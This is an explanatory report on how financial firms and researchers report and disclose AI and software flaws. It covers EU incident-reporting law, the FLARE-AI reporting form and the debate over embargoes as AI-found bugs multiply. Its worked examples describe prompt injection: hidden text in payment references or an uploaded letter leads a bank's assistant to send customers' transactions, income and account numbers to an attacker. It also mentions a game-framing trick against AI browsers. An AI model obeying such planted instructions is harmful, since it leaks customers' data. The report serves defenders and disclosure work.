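Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and provide an address for reports. Their contact point may not rely solely on automated tools. This should help researchers who get only an automatic reply, as PromptArmor did from OpenAI. Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and, once an update is available, publish a description of what they fixed. In justified cases, they may delay publication to give users time to install the update.

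These duties last for a support period of at least five years in most cases. The reporting duty continues even after support ends.

Products already on the market are subject to the reporting duty now, but the other requirements apply to them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after the December date. An update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its risks. Adding an assistant that sends customers' account data to an outside model would plausibly count, though the firm might then have to make only the modified part comply. An older banking app with no such change could continue without the disclosure policy the Act requires for new apps.

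Article 64 allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the reporting duty or the main security requirements. The maximum fine for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €5 million or 1% of turnover. Small firms cannot be fined solely for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The fines start later than the reporting duty. As enacted, the Act brought forward the reporting article and the rules on the bodies that assess products, but not Article 64, which sets the fines. An authority would therefore probably have difficulty fining a firm under Article 64 for failing to report an attack in the autumn of 2026.

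### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national authority, even if the system caused harm without a security failure. Neither DORA nor the Cyber Resilience Act covers such harm. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

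A serious incident can involve death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The training company AI CERTs reports that the Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a biased credit-scoring system that systematically excludes certain groups. This can happen without an attacker, so it is a behaviour flaw that security bounty programmes would usually reject.

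The Article 73 duty has no practical effect for lenders yet, because it applies to high-risk systems and the rules for those systems have been postponed. Amendments passed in 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products under EU product-safety law now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that AI for judging people's creditworthiness is high-risk, so the December 2027 date applies to it.

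Most customer assistants are not high-risk under the AI Act. If an assistant tells shopkeepers the wrong period for disputing a card payment, Article 73 will not apply even after 2027, and the shopkeepers will have to rely on payment and consumer law. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. These reports concern the model, so they do not replace a bank's report about its own app.

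### An attack on a payment firm's assistant

Suppose an Irish payment firm offers a phone app in several EU countries. The firm wrote the software for the app's assistant, which uses a licensed model. At 10:00 on a Monday, its staff confirm from the logs that text in payment references has made the assistant send some customers' transaction lists to an unknown server. At 14:00, they classify the incident as major under DORA. At 16:00 on Wednesday, they block the assistant from contacting outside addresses.

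| Who must hear | What the firm sends | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisor (DORA) | Initial notification | Monday 18:00 |
| | Intermediate report | Thursday 18:00, if the firm sent the first one at the deadline |
| | Final report | One month after the intermediate report |
| Irish CSIRT and ENISA (Cyber Resilience Act) | Early warning | Tuesday 10:00 |
| | Fuller notification | Thursday 10:00 |
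| | Final report | Wednesday 16:00, two weeks after the block |
| Data protection authority (General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR) | Notice of a personal data breach | Thursday 10:00 |
| Affected customers (all three laws) | What happened and how to protect themselves | No fixed hour; without undue delay |
| Model provider (DORA) | Request to investigate and mitigate | No fixed hour |

The report to the supervisor has the shortest deadline, which depends on when the firm decides that the incident is major. The early warning to the CSIRT must identify the product and, if the firm knows, the countries where it is available, but it need not explain the attack. On the form, the firm must choose between an exploited vulnerability and a severe incident. This leak could be either, and the table is based on the firm reporting it as an exploited vulnerability.

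The firm does not report under Article 73 of the AI Act, because a payment assistant of this kind is not a high-risk system. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require the firm to report vulnerabilities in a component to its maintainer. Until then, the basis for the firm's request to the model provider is DORA and any further terms in the contract.

The message to customers needs the most care. It should tell them that their transaction data leaked and that fraudsters may quote real payments to them. Customers don't need the attack text, which other criminals could try on banks that haven't blocked it yet.

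### If a researcher finds the flaw first

Suppose instead that a researcher reports the same weakness on that Monday, having tested it only between two of her own accounts, and the firm finds no sign that anyone else has used it. Nearly all the deadlines in the table would no longer apply. The vulnerability does not count as actively exploited, because she is not a malicious actor. The firm also has no major incident to report to its supervisor, and no customer's data has gone to a stranger.

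The firm may still tell the authorities voluntarily. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone, including researchers, report a vulnerability voluntarily, but as of October ENISA planned to add voluntary reporting in a later phase of the platform. For now, she or the firm can directly contact the national CSIRT that coordinates disclosures, which can mediate much as CERT/CC does in the United States.

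The firm's remaining duties, under DORA's Article 10, take longer. It must record the vulnerability, rank it, reduce the risk, verify that the measure worked and ask the model provider to investigate. It must also follow its own procedure on whether to inform clients or the public. None of these duties has a deadline in hours, so the firm and the researcher can agree on an embargo.

If she had used a real customer's account and seen that person's transactions, the firm might have been legally required to report a personal data breach within 72 hours, even if her intentions were good. This is another reason for a disclosure policy to tell researchers to use their own accounts, and for the firm to give them test accounts if they can't easily open two.

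The firm needs good logs to conclude reliably that nobody has exploited the flaw. It should search the assistant's past requests for unusual addresses and check old payment references for hidden instructions. If it finds on day 20 that an attacker exploited the flaw in the spring, the 24-hour reporting period starts when the firm is reasonably certain of that, and the embargo does not suspend it. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act creates an awkward incentive to keep poor logs, since a firm that does so will seldom find the reliable evidence that obliges it to report. A supervisor can partly correct this by asking how the firm checked for exploitation.

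## FLARE-AI: one report for every firm a flaw affects

EU law determines which authorities a firm must notify after an attack. It does little for a researcher who finds the same flaw in several firms' products and has to tell each firm separately. The security company LayerX disclosed such a flaw in mid-2026. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) reports that it affected web browsers with built-in AI, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. An attacker who convinced the model that it was playing a game could get the browser to try to hack a website. LayerX says the browsers' makers have fixed the problem.

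A flaw can also arise from how the systems of a bank, its chatbot supplier and a model provider interact, and testers can miss it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that most adversarial testing of AI looks at individual models and overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact.

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to get one report to everyone who needs it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its design and the survey they based it on in *FLARE-AI*.

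### What twelve reporting systems ask for

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI, one each to Anthropic and Google), and the rest to security coordinators, public databases of AI failures and similar bodies. The OECD's system is a framework that some governments use among themselves, and it has no public form yet. The researchers examined ten of the systems between July and September 2025, so some details are out of date. For example, Anthropic has since moved its reports to a different programme.

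They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The security researchers among them tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found. None of the 32 organisations was a bank, a payment firm or a financial regulator.

The survey identified five problems. The first was that people didn't know where to report flaws. Many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. They were also unsure what would happen to a report, which varies by system. Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine offer a way to make a report public, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

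Second, the systems accept different things. Some take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they classify harm in incompatible ways.

The third problem was the information the forms collect. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. A form with more fields doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's form covers 11 of the kinds the researchers looked for, while the AI Incident Database's form, with 19 fields, covers only 9. Developers said that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name.

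Fourth, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the finding or is about to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

The fifth problem is evidence that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material. A researcher who attaches it to a report may be committing a crime. Only one of the 12 forms, the AI Incident Database's, includes guidance on this.

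### Eight steps and six required fields

FLARE-AI's form has eight steps. The first has three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form blocks the report and directs the person to the proper authorities.

The other two answers sort reports into four types. A weakness that an attacker could use but that has harmed nobody yet is a vulnerability, and it becomes a security incident once an attacker uses it. If a payment firm's assistant gives customers the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment, that would be a hazard until a customer loses money, and then a real-world incident.

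In the second step the reporter enters optional contact details and the affected system, which can be "unknown". Later steps cover the harm, the description, the evidence and any plans to publish. The form shows only the questions that fit the earlier answers, so someone reporting a hazard does not see questions about an attacker's methods. When the reporter selects a product, the form also displays the maker's usage policies, which makes it easier to identify the rule the behaviour broke.

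The consultation changed some of these questions. The form now asks separately about severity for individuals and for society, because academic researchers pointed out that a flattering chatbot may do little harm to any one user but a lot of harm across millions. In the eighth step, the reporter can download the report and choose who should receive it.

A full report has up to 30 fields, but only six are required. The output is in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information, such as the product's name or version, so that a recipient's software can convert the report into the recipient's own format.

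The labels depend on the reporter's answers, which can be misleading, as the paper's own sample report shows. The sample describes a test in which researchers used OpenAI's API to extract the final layer of two models. It labels the test a privacy compromise and says it caused real-world harm, although the only information it mentions is OpenAI's trade secrets. A firm that sorted reports by these labels alone could easily send this one to the wrong team.

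### Who receives the reports

Longpre and colleagues write that reporters can select from dozens of AI developers, agencies, databases and coordinators, and that several organisations have committed to connect to the system. But in the launch announcement of 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) call FLARE-AI a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations, which they don't name. For all other organisations, the reporter gets a file and a list of suggested recipients.

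CERT/CC is the only recipient that the project's members have publicly identified as connected to FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, FLARE-AI can submit reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle cases. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it warrants disclosure, contact the affected developers and the firms that build on their products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the form, but that does not necessarily mean they accept reports from it.

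A report sent to VINCE may no longer get CISA involved. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that CISA would open its own platform on 17 September 2026 and require all reports to go through it after 17 November. If that went ahead as planned, anyone who wants CISA to act has to submit the report there themselves unless FLARE-AI also connects to the new platform.

The original plan, which Longpre and many of the same colleagues set out in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), went further. It proposed standard flaw reports and rules of engagement for researchers. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises their other recommendations, which include legal protection for researchers, bounties for flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone affected. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes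 the proposal as a way for outsiders to report flaws and to track whether developers address them.

FLARE-AI provides the standard report and some of the routing, and relies on CERT/CC and similar bodies for the work a coordination centre would do. It has no public list of reports and does not let the public track repairs, though Knight compares it to Downdetector, a site that compiles users' reports of service outages.

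### A leak from a lender's assistant

Suppose a lender has an AI assistant that helps people apply for mortgages and reads the documents they upload. An applicant uploads a reference from her landlord, who hid instructions in it for the assistant. When she asks whether any documents are missing, the assistant follows those instructions and displays an image whose web address includes her income and account number. Loading the image sends both to the landlord's server. A researcher discovers the flaw using invented documents and her own server, and the attack works in 14 of 40 tries. She can see which model the assistant uses, but not that the lender bought the assistant from a supplier with many other customers.

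On FLARE-AI, she answers that the flaw has caused no harm yet, that an attacker could use it, and that it involves no child sexual abuse material. These answers make her submission a vulnerability report. The system suggests sending it to the model's provider, because she named the model, and to CERT/CC, because it describes a security flaw.

The lender is probably missing from the list, which consists mainly of AI developers, coordinators and databases. She would have to find the lender's security contact and send the downloaded report herself. The system cannot suggest the supplier either, since she does not know the supplier exists. Longpre and colleagues leave the handling of flaws that spread through API dependencies, fine-tuning or shared training data to future work. That is a large gap for finance, where a bank or lender often builds on another firm's model.

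Each recipient needs a different part of what the researcher knows:

| Recipient | What it needs | What to withhold during the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | The letter with the hidden text, the steps to reproduce the leak, the time and session number, and the address that received the data | Details of the same flaw at other lenders |
| Model provider | The hidden text, the model and version if known, the fact that access was through another firm's product, and the success rate | Session details and documents that could identify applicants |
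| Coordinator | The affected products, the firms already told, any plans to publish, and enough detail to test similar products | Applicants' documents |
| Supplier's other customers | A warning to block pictures from outside addresses | The hidden text and the first lender's name |
| Public incident database | Nothing yet | The whole report |

The session number lets the lender find the test in its logs and then search for similar requests from real attackers. The provider keeps its own records, so the session number is of little use to it unless the lender supplies the matching request number. Engineers at both firms can use the success rate to work out how many tries they need.

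In FLARE-AI's design, developers receive the full technical details and incident databases receive only public information. During an embargo, however, even a one-line summary could reveal too much. Anyone who learns that the lender's assistant can be made to leak documents by hidden text in an uploaded letter knows what to try. The researcher should leave the databases unselected and send them a report after publication. She may also have to prepare separate versions for the lender and the provider, since the paper does not describe how to divide the details between them.

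### Keeping several repairs in step

The lender might block outside pictures within a day. The supplier would have to change its software for every customer, and the provider might need months to make its model more resistant to hidden instructions. If the researcher published as soon as the lender was safe, the supplier's other customers would still be exposed.

A coordinator is most useful at this point. CERT/CC could ask the lender which company built the assistant, warn that supplier and try to get everyone to agree on a disclosure date. It could also check whether other firms' assistants have the same weakness. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at CERT/CC's parent institute and co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who report a problem in one system do not look for it across all the vendors that might share it. CERT/CC can then publish one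 vulnerability note covering all the affected vendors, in a format that security software can also read.

Cases that involve many firms are hard to track. The Vultron protocol, which Householder published through the same institute in 2022, is a formal model of such cases. It describes each case by its current state and the changes that can follow.

In the mortgage case, the lender might have blocked the leak by day ten, while the supplier was still testing an update and the provider hadn't replied. The embargo would still protect the supplier's other customers. If a journalist published the attack, that protection would end, and the supplier would have to release its update early or tell customers to switch the assistant off. A shared description of these stages helps everyone see who is still exposed, but the firms may still disagree about when to publish, which is one reason CERT/CC has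 its 45-day rule.

### More recipients, and no duty to act

Sending a report to more firms makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 2% chance of leaking the finding during the embargo, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three recipients and about 33% with 20. The 2% is invented, but the risk rises quickly at any plausible rate.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers and that people could abuse the distribution system. They reply that reporters control who receives a report and that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. This limits what an attacker could steal from FLARE-AI itself, but each recipient still has a copy. The claim about storage also seems to conflict with the technical appendix, which describes ways for recipients to search for reports and export them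 in bulk, since this would require someone to store the reports.

Reporters may also have less control over who receives their report than it seems, because the form preselects recipients and many people accept defaults. For an unpatched vulnerability, it would be safer for the form to preselect only the affected firm and one coordinator, who could bring in others as needed.

Recipients may also get more reports than they can read. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a co-author of the 2025 proposal, told Knight that such schemes have to manage a large number of reports, many of them not serious. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. That effort discourages bad reports as well as good ones. If 100 people each sent a report to 12 organisations and each copy took 15 minutes to read, the recipients would spend 300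 hours reading them.

FLARE-AI collects the information that helps firms sort reports quickly. It also gives each report its own identifier, so two firms can tell that they have received the same one. The identifier doesn't help when two people describe the same flaw in different words. Security researchers suggested software that would recognise such duplicates by their meaning, but Longpre and colleagues don't include it in the changes they list. Steps to reproduce the flaw are optional, so a report that meets the minimum requirements may still give an engineer nothing to test.

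Even a well-sorted report does not oblige anyone to fix the flaw, so the lender and the model provider can each leave the repair to the other. CERT/CC can put pressure on both by publishing, and a lender in the EU would have to record the vulnerability under DORA. But FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators, so a firm with legal reporting duties would have to meet them separately.

Chowdhury also said that reporting schemes need credible organisations behind them. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 could help provide that backing. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on it. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, in *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, says the bill would create a voluntary federal programme for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their models. A substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026)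 provides for a national database of AI flaws, either as a new database or as an addition to an existing one. Because reporting would be voluntary, a developer could still ignore a flaw or keep it out of the database.

There are no published figures on how many reports FLARE-AI has delivered since its launch, or whether any led to a repair. The available evidence comes from the sessions with early versions, which exposed confusing terms and missing answer options that the developers then fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and triage to later research. A useful first measurement would be how often reports reach affected firms that the reporter would not otherwise have told, and whether those firms reply.

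## How AI-assisted bug finding shortens the time for a fix

FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send, but by 2026 many software maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. Researchers were using language models to search code for vulnerabilities, and several researchers would often find the same one within days of each other. An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If anyone with the same tool can find it, 90 days of secrecy may mostly keep users from learning that they are at risk.

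Most of the evidence concerns bugs in ordinary code. Banks run a lot of that code, and part of the argument also applies to their AI assistants.

### The argument on oss-security

Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, free software for running cloud services. On 28 April 2026 he posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to oss-security, a public mailing list for discussing open-source software security. Stanley (2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. He was tempted to assume that other people could easily find the same vulnerabilities, and to stop handling these reports under embargo. He also worried that AI companies train their models on users' prompts, so a developer who asked a chatbot to help fix a secret flaw might help a later user find it.

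Maintainers replied in the same thread over the next month. Stanley said the next day that his projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, but that handling so many reports privately was causing accidents that broke embargoes before fixes were ready. More people could help with the repairs if the reports were public. Colleagues had meanwhile given him two reasons to keep the old process. First, new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than his longest embargo. This delay addresses the worry about prompts, but not the case where two researchers run the same model on the same code. Second, searching with these models is slow and expensive, so repeating a find isn't trivial.

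Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), had already given up on long embargoes. "Embargoes now play against security," he wrote, because users stay exposed to anyone else who finds the same problem. He removes unneeded details from the notes that accompany a code change and releases the fix at once. Yves-Alexis Perez, whom Greg KH quoted in a reply, objected that people who build on the software then miss changes that matter for security. CISA and its partners object to the "silent fix" for a similar reason.

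Lucas Holt, who works on the small, free operating system MidnightBSD, pointed out that a hobbyist with a day job can't patch anything during working hours. He would not expect 90 days' notice before a flaw is published, but he would like a few days. Even if an AI tool writes the fix, he has to test it, and a release takes him several hours. He asked anyone who publishes immediately to include a possible patch. Brian May warned that simple patches can hide serious flaws. He recalled a 2006 change to the encryption software in Debian, a version of Linux, that made encryption keys easy to guess. Nobody noticed for well over a year.

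### How often two people find the same bug

The case against embargoes depends mainly on how likely an attacker is to find the flaw before the fix arrives. Attackers rarely reveal what they have found, so the maintainers used duplicate reports as a rough guide. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a company that sells Linux, had seen independent groups report the same issue during an embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that the kernel developers received duplicates in the few days they needed to merge a fix. Douglas Bagnall estimated that researchers report "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once.

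An account called ROI AI, posting from a company's sales address, said it had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of OpenStack's bugs drew duplicates, as at Samba, and the reports were independent, the chance of a dozen reports all being unique would be less than 1%. But Bachmeyer, another participant, replied that many maintainers no longer answer poor AI-generated reports, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that a report was unique. He also suspected that ROI AI was a language model promoting a product.

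The maintainers' evidence is better, but it doesn't justify treating every AI-found bug as public. Bagnall estimated that about two-thirds of Samba's valid bugs had only one reporter. Holt noted that researchers concentrate on large, popular projects, so duplicates are probably rarer elsewhere. But the estimate leaves out anyone who found a bug and didn't report it, including the attackers who matter most.

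Bagnall argued for keeping some coordination even if secrecy is weak, because language models make it easier to turn a patch into a working attack, so it has become more important for everyone to patch at the same time. A published fix may do little to hide the flaw it repairs, as the Linux vulnerability Dirty Frag showed. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Hyunwoo Kim reported the vulnerability under an embargo that was to last until 12 May. A third party broke the embargo on 7 May, and Kim then published the details before all the patches were ready.

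The creator of at least one attack in circulation, quoted by James (2026) in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, had worked backwards from a fix the developers had already published, not from a leak. Another researcher had publicly pointed out that the fix resembled the repair of a recent, serious flaw. The developers had kept only the fix's importance secret, and that will get harder to do as tools get better at reading code.

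### The kernel's rule and the effect on triage

Reports to the Linux kernel's private security list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day in the two years to March 2026, according to Tarreau's figures in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. That is a 12- to 35-fold increase. Most of the reports were sound, but researchers couldn't see what others had sent to the list, so maintainers spent their time telling people about fixes that were weeks old. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

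The kernel developers changed their rules that May. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public. The researcher can write to the public lists but should not post a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug. She should instead mention that she has one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. She should also get a proposed fix from her AI tool and test it before reporting the bug. The developers warn that they may ignore reports that skip these steps.

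Bugs that are not yet public can still have a short embargo. The developers prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready, but they will wait up to seven days if the reporter or an affected party asks, or up to 14 days in exceptional cases. They delay a fix only to coordinate testing and large rollouts. The period starts when a robust fix exists, whereas CERT/CC's 45 days start with the first report.

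Torvalds proposed the rule on the kernel's mailing list, where Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected to it. Peisach argued that even if anyone could find a bug, few people have found it, and announcing the bug draws attention to it. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a codebase contains a finite number of bugs. The objection is reasonable for a bug that only one person has reported. Withholding the reproducer partly addresses this concern, although a skilled attacker may need only the description. A project may also receive fewer reports if it handles them publicly. ROI AI wrote that it would not have reported one serious OpenStack bug if it had known that the report would become public.

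Other projects have changed how they take reports. Coopersmith, of the software company Oracle, told the list that the maintainers of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree with Stanley. According to Bachmeyer, the project behind the data-transfer tool curl had to cancel its bug bounty because of worthless AI-generated submissions. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reports that GitHub now has a public bounty and a private one. Private bounties are usually open only to invited researchers. This keeps out many bad reports, but a newcomer with a good report may wait longer for an answer.

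A bank that opens a reporting channel today should expect both bad reports and duplicate reports of real flaws. Bad reports waste time, but staff can reject them. Fifty correct reports of the same flaw are harder to handle, because staff have to read each one and match it to the others before closing it.

### The deadlines OpenAI and Anthropic set for others

AI labs now report flaws in other people's software as well as receiving reports about their own. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a policy for flaws that OpenAI finds in third-party software, by manual review or with AI. OpenAI reports these flaws privately first and sets no deadline by default. It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer collaboration to fix properly. It reserves the right to publish, for example when it sees a public interest.

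Setting no deadline is considerate towards a maintainer with hundreds of reports to work through. But OpenAI wrote this policy in June 2025, before the duplicate reports that Lang and Kroah-Hartman described. If independent researchers find the same bug within days, giving the maintainer more time also gives attackers more time to exploit it. Slow vendors are also under less pressure to fix a bug when there is no deadline.

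Anthropic has shortened its disclosure deadline from 90 days. Under the current version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, it aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch comes out, if that is sooner. It can wait longer for a compelling security reason. The security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and another 168 that would reach it within a month.

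Anthropic also promises to send reports only as fast as maintainers can handle them. This helps keep maintainers from being overwhelmed, but they can't fix a flaw that Anthropic hasn't yet reported to them.

Maintainers appear to be far behind. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12%. In late May, it had reported 1,596 and knew of patches for 97. Between those dates, it reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by late May, 967 of those flaws still had no known patch in November. Some maintainers may have fixed bugs without telling Anthropic, so the true number of unpatched flaws could be lower. But keeping a 30-day deadline for so many flaws would probably mean publishing some that attackers could still use.

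These policies cover other people's software, so they do not limit how long OpenAI or Anthropic may take to repair a flaw in its own model.

### Financial firms find flaws faster than they fix them

Banks use a great deal of open-source software and also run AI tools on their own systems. In September 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published firms' accounts of using the most advanced models for security. The models were finding vulnerabilities faster than the firms could respond. In some cases experts rejected a substantial share of the findings, but the genuine ones still put pressure on the people who write, test and install fixes.

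The FCA asks firms to look for bottlenecks in checking findings, testing patches, approving emergency changes and proving that a flaw is fixed. It also reports that models can combine several low-rated flaws into one serious attack. A firm that sets its deadlines by rating each flaw separately, as First American did, could leave all the flaws used in such an attack unfixed for months. The review does not measure how far behind firms are, and it introduces no new rules.

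On 19 November the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, went a little further with non-binding "effective practices". Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports their warning that advanced AI can let attackers exploit a vulnerability within hours or days instead of weeks or months. The regulators want firms to replace periodic patching with exposure management, which means continuously looking for any weakness an attacker could use, starting with systems that face the internet. They encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot patching", which does not interrupt the service.

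In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. This figure reflects expectations rather than actual harm, but 64% said vulnerability management and patching had gained the most management attention as a result.

FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information on cyber threats, has given the most specific advice on speed. In April, its *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) told firms to cut their repair deadlines to "days, not weeks". An updated advisory changed this to hours or days, depending on exposure and risk. Firms should assume by default that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or soon will be.

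Two other recommendations in the advisories are hard to combine with how open-source maintainers now work. FS-ISAC wants firms to join vendor programmes that give them fixes before the public release. This requires an embargo, which the kernel developers no longer offer for bugs that researchers found with AI. FS-ISAC also suggests that firms deliberately wait before adopting new open-source software, so that other people find the problems first. A bank can delay new features and still install security fixes at once, but only if it can tell which updates contain the fixes. When a maintainer like Tarreau leaves the security details out of a change, the bank may delay a security fix by mistake.

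The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is more concerned about many firms failing together. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that AI lets attackers find and exploit one weakness in shared software at many institutions almost at once. They expect poorer countries to fare worse because their banks often have fewer security staff and rely on small vendors that patch slowly. Early publication would therefore hurt these banks most and do little harm to banks that can patch overnight.

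A chart in the same paper shows a sharp fall since 2018 in the average time between a vulnerability's publication and its first confirmed exploitation. The time has probably fallen, but the chart may exaggerate by how much. If it groups vulnerabilities by year of publication, it leaves out recent ones that attackers have yet to exploit, which would make the recent averages too low. Adrian and colleagues also summarise work by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. That work favours risk-based regulation and includes a project on AI tools for assessing firms' cyber resilience. Their summary mentions no BIS deadline for patches.

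### Too slow or too hasty

Delaying a patch can leave a bank open to attack, but rushing it can break the bank's own systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, some of them at banks. Adrian and colleagues cite a February 2025 outage of TARGET, which settles large payments in euros, as a disruption that spread to core markets, though they do not attribute it to a hurried patch.

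One deadline can't suit every flaw, because sometimes waiting is the greater danger and sometimes rushing the fix is. If an attacker has a 1% chance each day of independently finding a secret flaw, the chance of a find is about 60% over a 90-day embargo and about 7% over seven days. With a daily chance of 0.1%, it is about 9% and 0.7%. Suppose a bank could release a fix six days sooner by skipping tests, but this would add two percentage points to the risk of an outage as harmful as the attack. Six more days of waiting carry a risk of about 6% at the higher daily rate, so the bank should hurry, but only about 0.6% at the lower rate, so it should finish the tests. These rates are all invented, and an attacker who finds the flaw has yet to exploit it.

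The daily risk jumps once a flaw is published, because attackers then know where to look, so testing a fix is much safer before publication than after. This supports the kernel's seven days of secrecy over either 90 days or none, because seven days covers the final tests and the rollout, when secrecy helps most, and leaves less time than 90 days for the secrecy to fail.

A bank can also reduce both risks by limiting the harm before it installs a patch. It might block the dangerous requests at the edge of its network within an hour, spend several days testing the patch, and then install it on a few machines before the rest. Walton adds that projects relying on AI for triage need very thorough automated tests, because people will check less of the work themselves.

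### Embargoes for flaws in AI assistants

Customers don't have to install fixes for a hosted assistant, so an embargo doesn't need to allow time for that. The bank in Positive Security's report repaired its assistant within hours of acknowledging the flaw. An embargo of a few days will often be enough for a flaw in one bank's own code. But if a supplier sells the same assistant to many lenders, each may need time to change its settings, which makes a coordinated disclosure date useful.

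Hosting also keeps the repair out of public view. An attacker could read the fix for Dirty Frag, but he can't normally read a change on a bank's server. He can still try the assistant before and after the change, and may infer from a new warning or a missing feature what the bank was worried about.

The chance that someone else will find the same flaw in an AI system is harder to estimate, because the duplicate counts on oss-security came from conventional software. It is probably high for some attacks, since PromptArmor found similar leaks in four vendors' products. Once a researcher publishes a method that works on one assistant, attackers can try it on others, so a bank should test its own assistant as soon as it reads about a flaw in a competitor's.

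The kernel's timetable fails when the weakness is in the model, because it starts only once there is a robust fix, and prompt injection may never have one. A bank that followed the same rule could keep a finding secret forever. CERT/CC avoids this problem by counting from the first report. The bank and the researcher could set a deadline of a week or two for blocking the route by which data leaks, then publish the finding and state plainly that hidden text can still mislead the model.

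The Linux kernel developers also reason that an issue nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and so is not a security bug. That is sensible for most code, but it could exclude real flaws in AI assistants, where an attack may work only some of the time. The UK regulators similarly point out that AI tools that search for weaknesses can give different results each time, so one clean scan is weak evidence that a system is safe.

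A rushed fix can also do damage here, though the damage may not look like an outage. An engineer who rewrites an assistant's instructions in an afternoon to stop a leak may also change its answers to customers about disputed card payments, without triggering an alert. Starting with a change outside the model is safer. FS-ISAC's updated advisory recommends that ordinary software, not the model, hold the credentials, check permissions and carry out approved actions. In a system built that way, the engineer can block outside web addresses in minutes without changing the model's answers.

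That doesn't help when the flaw is a wrong answer, such as an incorrect deadline for disputing a payment. Within hours, the bank can stop the assistant from answering the question, but correcting the model may take weeks. Customers need to know about the wrong answers before the model is corrected, because their time to dispute a payment is running out.

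## Public records of security findings and what "fixed" means on them

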